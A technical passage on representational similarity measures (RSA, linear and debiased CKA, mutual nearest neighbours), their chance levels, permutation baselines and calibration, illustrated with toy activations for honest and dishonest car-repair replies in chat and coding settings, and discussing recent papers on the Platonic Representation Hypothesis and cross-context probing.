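Let X hold the activations from one setting, with one row for each of n items, and let Y hold those from the other setting in the same order. Three scores are common:

```
RSA          = rank correlation between the distances |xᵢ − xⱼ| and |yᵢ − yⱼ|,
               over all pairs of items

linear CKA   = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),   with X and Y mean-centred

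mutual k-NN  = average over items i of  |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k
```

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures whether the two settings rank pairs of items from closest to farthest in the same order. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is high when pairs of items with large inner products in one setting also have large inner products in the other. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of each item's k closest items, N(i), shared by the two settings.

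Suppose a researcher puts the same four replies about a car in a chat and in a file that a coding agent reads:

| Reply | Casual chat | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| A: honest, gearbox | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| B: dishonest, gearbox | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C: honest, brakes | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| D: dishonest, brakes | (5, 3, 0) | (5, 0, 3) |

The first coordinate represents the topic in both settings. In the chat, dishonest replies are higher on the second coordinate. In the coding task nothing tracks honesty consistently, because the third coordinate is high for the honest gearbox reply and for the dishonest brakes reply. The distances, with their ranks in brackets, are:

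| Pair | AB | CD | AC | BD | BC | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 2.00 (1) | 3.00 (2) | 5.00 (3) | 5.10 (4) | 5.39 (5) | 5.83 (6) |
| Coding task | 2.00 (1) | 3.00 (2) | 5.39 (5) | 5.83 (6) | 5.00 (3) | 5.10 (4) |

The RSA score, which is the correlation between the ranks, is 0.54. CKA is 0.94 because it weights large differences heavily, and the largest difference is in topic. With k = 1, the mutual-neighbour score is 1 because every reply's nearest neighbour in both settings is the other reply on its topic. All three scores are positive even though the settings have only the topic in common.

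The scores also don't depend on which directions hold the structure. If the coding activations were (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2), (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 3), honesty would be consistent in both settings, all the distances would match, and all three scores would be 1. But the two honesty directions would be at right angles. Reversing the honesty direction in one setting wouldn't lower the scores either. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a cosine of 0 or −1 between the value directions.

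### Shuffling the correspondence between items

The usual null baseline keeps X fixed and shuffles the rows of Y, so the gearbox reply in the chat might be matched with the brakes reply in the coding task. The distances within each setting stay the same. Four items have 24 possible orders, and six of them, including the true one, give an RSA of at least 0.54, so p is 0.25.

Over all 24 orders, RSA averages 0, mutual nearest neighbours 0.33 and CKA 0.49. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives such chance levels in general. If two spaces containing the same n items are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. This is the chance level of the mutual-neighbour score, and it doesn't depend on the model's width. The chance level of CKA grows roughly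 with the width divided by n. RSA stayed near zero in the paper's simulations because it is already a correlation.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all reorderings:

```
average CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)
```

D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two sets of activations, computed from the n items themselves. For the four replies both are 1.48, and 1.48 / 3 gives the 0.49 above. If the activations vary equally in D directions, the formula comes to about D / (n + D):

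| Items | Chance CKA, D = 40 | Chance CKA, D = 3,584 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.26 |

Within one model, the effective dimension of the activations can vary across layers even though the width is constant. Raw CKA can therefore rise and fall across layers just because the activations spread over more directions at some layers than at others.

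The inflation persists when the two settings are related. Gröger and colleagues show that for a fixed number of items, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if its true value is, say, 0.25. One remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out each item's inner product with itself. According to Shi and colleagues, debiased CKA for n items averages exactly zero over all reorderings, with a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))), or 0.014 for 100 items.

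### Taking the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks will be similar, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues bound the excess by a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If a 32-layer model is compared with itself across two settings, comparing all pairs of layers instead of only matching layers increases M from 32 to 1,024, which raises the bound by a factor of 1.4.

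Their correction repeats the search over layers in every reordering, as in the shuffled-label test. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, and in their simulations such scores still rose with the number of layers. They then convert the observed score s into a calibrated score:

```
calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),   or 0 if s is below τ
```

Here τ is the 95th percentile of the null scores and the observed score combined. With s = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. The paper recommends at least 200 reorderings. This takes little compute for CKA and neighbour scores, because the inner products or neighbour lists are computed only once.

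### What calibration did to claims of convergence

Gröger and colleagues developed the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that capable models converge on one representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions, and measured how closely the best-layer score tracked the capability of the language model:

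| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. Calibration removed the trend, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance.

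Shi and colleagues argue in an October 2026 reply that calibration can remove a real trend, because the threshold τ for a maximum over layers tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the highest score. Suppose the best score is 0.40 in a small model and 0.50 in a large one, and the highest chance level across layers is 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one. If τ equals those chance levels, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the small model now scores higher. If the chance level at the highest-scoring layer is 0.10 in both models, calibrating that layer alone gives 0.33 and 0.44, which keeps the original order.

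They tested this on four families of language models, each paired with 17 vision models. The trend here is the rank correlation between CKA and model size within a family:

| Family | Trend of best-layer CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. Calibrated CKA at a layer fixed in advance kept the sign of its trend in all four families. That supports the argument, but LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, so no trend in them can reach a p-value below 1/6. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues hadn't predicted. Preprocessing mattered just as much. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, replacing the original preprocessing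 with plain length normalisation changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

The two papers also report different results for debiased CKA. After calibration, its trend collapsed in Gröger and colleagues' data but changed by at most 0.06 in the reply. With 1,024 items, the chance values of debiased CKA have a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so calibration should have little effect, and the collapse is hard to explain. Part of the difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled model families and ranked models by capability, whereas Shi and colleagues worked within families and ranked models by size.

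The dispute is about comparing calibrated maxima between models. It doesn't affect the p-value for a single maximum, which remains valid if every reordering repeats the search over layers. Someone comparing two settings within one model can avoid most of these problems by choosing the layer in advance and using debiased CKA.

Neighbour scores depend on the size of the set. When Shi and colleagues enlarged the set of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept k at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger set, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so overlap depends on finer distinctions. Two neighbour scores are therefore comparable only if k is about the same fraction of n. A high neighbour score also doesn't mean that distances agree. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*,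 required shared neighbours to lie at similar distances too, and the trend with capability flattened as they tightened this requirement.

### The same items in one model

A correspondence shuffle tests whether two spaces are related at all. Even an image model and a language model passed in all 204 cases, so one model reading the same replies in two settings will almost certainly pass too. The gearbox replies will lie closer to one another than to the brakes replies in both settings, regardless of any change in honesty, so a p-value of 0.001 from this test is not evidence of a shared value.

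A stricter shuffle reorders items only within a topic. Gröger and colleagues recommend this for grouped data, where an ordinary shuffle gives invalid p-values. As with label shuffles, the restriction also keeps the effect of topic in the null. In the four-item example, this shuffle can swap A with B, C with D, both or neither. The four RSA scores are 1, 0.89, 0.54 and 0.43, and their average is 0.71. The real score is 0.54, so p is 0.75, and the apparent similarity is no greater than topic alone would produce. In the variant where honesty is consistent in both settings, the real score of 1 is the highest of the four.

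If each topic has one honest and one dishonest reply, t topics allow 2ᵗ reorderings. Swapping the replies in every topic at once barely changes the distances, because these scores ignore the sign of a value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore usually about 2/2ᵗ, as with sign flips.

A score can beat a within-topic shuffle without reflecting honesty, because the shuffle breaks the match in wording as well as the match in honesty. If each topic has several honest and several dishonest replies, the researcher can add a shuffle within topic *and* honesty, which breaks only the match in wording. Suppose RSA is 0.85 for the real order, 0.68 on average after shuffling within topic and honesty, and 0.60 after shuffling within topic alone. Then honesty accounts for roughly 0.08 of the score, and the wording of individual replies for roughly 0.17.

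Another option is to measure surface similarity and remove it statistically. The researcher builds a third set of distances S from features such as topic, shared words and length, and computes the partial correlation:

```
(r_XY − r_XS · r_YS) / √((1 − r_XS²)(1 − r_YS²))
```

If the two settings correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.85 with the surface distances, a correlation of 0.28 remains after the regression. In the four-item example, with topic as the only surface feature, the regression lowers the score from 0.54 to −0.45. Cui and colleagues proposed this kind of regression for both RSA and CKA in 2022. It removes only what S measures, so if S is a crude measure of topic, some of the effect of topic stays in the score. It can also remove part of the value's own effect when the value changes the wording, as kindness does.

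A third comparison uses items that don't involve the value. For honesty, these could be an equal number of replies on the same topics that make no claim about the car, such as offers to explain the note. If these neutral replies have an RSA of 0.90 across settings and the honest and dishonest ones also score 0.90, the score gives no particular support to a shared representation of honesty. It doesn't refute one either, because if honesty makes up only 5% of the squared distances, RSA would be nearly the same whether or not its representation was shared across settings.

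Subtracting the dishonest reply's activations from the honest reply's within each pair, before computing any distances, removes most of the effect of topic. The score then measures how the effect of honesty varies between pairs. If honesty has exactly the same effect on every pair, all the differences are equal, so the distances between them are zero and there is nothing to compare. The effect common to all pairs has to be tested with a direction in activation space.

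### Concepts across contexts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report one of the highest within-model scores. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Before each description the model saw 1 to 120 worked examples, whose choice and number defined the context. They computed the distances between the object representations in each context and used RSA to compare these distances across contexts. The similarity to the 120-example context was 0.800 with one example and 0.970 with 24. They conclude that the model has a context-independent structure of concepts.

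A score of 0.970 shows that the relations between objects stay largely the same when the examples change. However, these contexts differ much less than a chat and a coding task do, because they share the same task, format and descriptions. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for this comparison. The score with one example is more informative, because it already reaches 0.800 with almost no guidance from the context.

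The descriptions don't change, so the rise from 0.800 to 0.970 shows that the examples affect the geometry. One explanation is that a single example isn't enough for the model to identify the task. Accuracy also rose, from 79.5% to 89.5%. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.976 between accuracy and similarity to the 120-example geometry, but both rise with the number of examples, which would produce a high correlation even if they weren't directly related.

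Broad categories could also account for much of the score. The objects include animals, food and tools, and the score might still be high if the representations in one context kept these categories apart but scrambled the animals among themselves. The database labels objects by category, so shuffling them within categories would show how much of the 0.970 depends on finer distinctions. A second test would describe the same object, such as the moon, differently in the two contexts. Xu and colleagues found that the model names objects consistently from different descriptions. This makes it plausible that the geometry would also stay similar, but consistent naming is behaviour and doesn't establish that.

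### Training in one setting and testing in the other

A transfer test depends on direction. The researcher trains a classifier to tell honest from dishonest replies in casual chat and applies it unchanged to a coding task, then trains another on the coding task and applies it to chat. Neuroscientists call the result cross-condition generalisation performance.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* tests a model on a guessing game in text. The model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right" and receives a reward. The correct answer for every word flips at unannounced points. The hidden rule, the response and the size of the reward combine to make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The paper measures transfer for all 35, so the hidden rule can be compared with many arbitrary distinctions. It also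 reports ordinary decoding accuracy, since a model can represent a distinction clearly in each condition without representing it the same way across conditions. Early layers mostly encoded the word the model had just read, and the geometry of the hidden rule appeared in the middle and later layers.

In the toy activations at the beginning of the report, the two honesty directions have a cosine of 0.44, yet the casual direction (2, 2, 1) ranks the coding replies perfectly. The honest replies score 32 and 34, and the dishonest ones 28 and 30. But the midpoint between the casual groups is 28.5, so a classifier with that threshold labels one dishonest reply honest, and its accuracy is 75%. Going from coding to casual also gives a perfect ranking and 75% accuracy. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy distinguishes a direction that fails from a threshold that has shifted.

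Good transfer also doesn't require similar directions. If honest and dishonest replies lie five standard deviations apart and the variation within each group is equal in all directions, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the best one still has an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that learned a surface feature present in both settings, such as bad news, will also transfer.

The paper's two null baselines for directions, described earlier, test different aspects of transfer. Shuffling the labels in the training setting tests whether those labels carry any information about the other setting. Reordering the coordinates comes closer to testing for a shared direction, but it is easy to beat if one outlier coordinate carries a surface feature in both settings, because the reordering moves that coordinate. Training on courtesy in casual chat and testing on honesty in coding would be a harder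 comparison than either baseline.

### When the same items appear in training and test

If the same replies appear in both settings, a classifier can do well by recognising them. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, documented this error in research that decodes what people see from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one public dataset, ten people each saw 72 images 72 times. Of the 19 papers that used it to decode image category, 18 trained and tested on responses to the same images. Recordings of one person seeing one image resemble each other, so a classifier could recognise the images even though no recording was in both the training and test sets.

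To measure the effect, they trained each classifier once and tested it twice, once on new responses to the training images and once on responses to new images. The published methods overestimated accuracy by 4.46–7.42%, with larger overestimates for more accurate classifiers. When they assigned the images to meaningless categories, the classifiers could decode those too, as long as the test used images from training.

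The meaningless categories also make a good test for language models. The researcher labels the replies at random, keeps the same labels in both settings, then trains a classifier in one setting and tests it in the other. Any average score above 0.5 comes from the classifier recognising items. This is another form of the joint shuffle. Shuffling only the training labels would miss the problem, because the test labels would no longer match what the classifier had memorised.

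As a remedy, Kilgallen and colleagues recommend splitting the data by stimulus. To compare honesty across contexts, for example, this means training on some of the mechanic's notes in casual chat and testing on other notes in coding. Related items should stay on the same side of the split, as they do for split halves. The token activations from a single reply should also stay together, because dividing them at random would put nearly identical contexts in both the training and test sets.

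### Symmetries in the set of items

Similarity scores can also be too low, because two representations that support the same computations may arrange the items differently. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or not at all if the cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a suitably adjusted linear readout can still recover the stimulus exactly, whatever the value of φ.

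The similarities between stimuli do change with φ. For stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the inner product between neighbouring stimuli is sin φ · cos φ, and opposite stimuli always have an inner product of 0. With φ = 0, all four stimuli are equally dissimilar. With φ = 45°, neighbours have an inner product of 0.5. RSA between the two codes is undefined, because the distances in the φ = 0 code are all equal and can't be ranked. Linear CKA is 0.82, which is exactly the chance level given by the formula above, so by this measure the two codes are no more similar than chance even though they carry the same information.

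Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a change preserves similarities only if it rotates or reflects the activations. The codes are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If the model has to treat 0 degrees differently from other angles, φ matters.

Honest and dishonest replies aren't interchangeable in this way, so the result doesn't apply to honesty. It could apply to other content in the items that has a circular order, such as compass directions, months or times of day. The risk is probably smaller within one model than between models, since the same weights process both settings and only the context could rotate the code. Still, if such a set has a low RSA score but the model answers questions about it equally well in both settings, the researcher can repeat the comparison with items that have no circular order before concluding that the representations differ.
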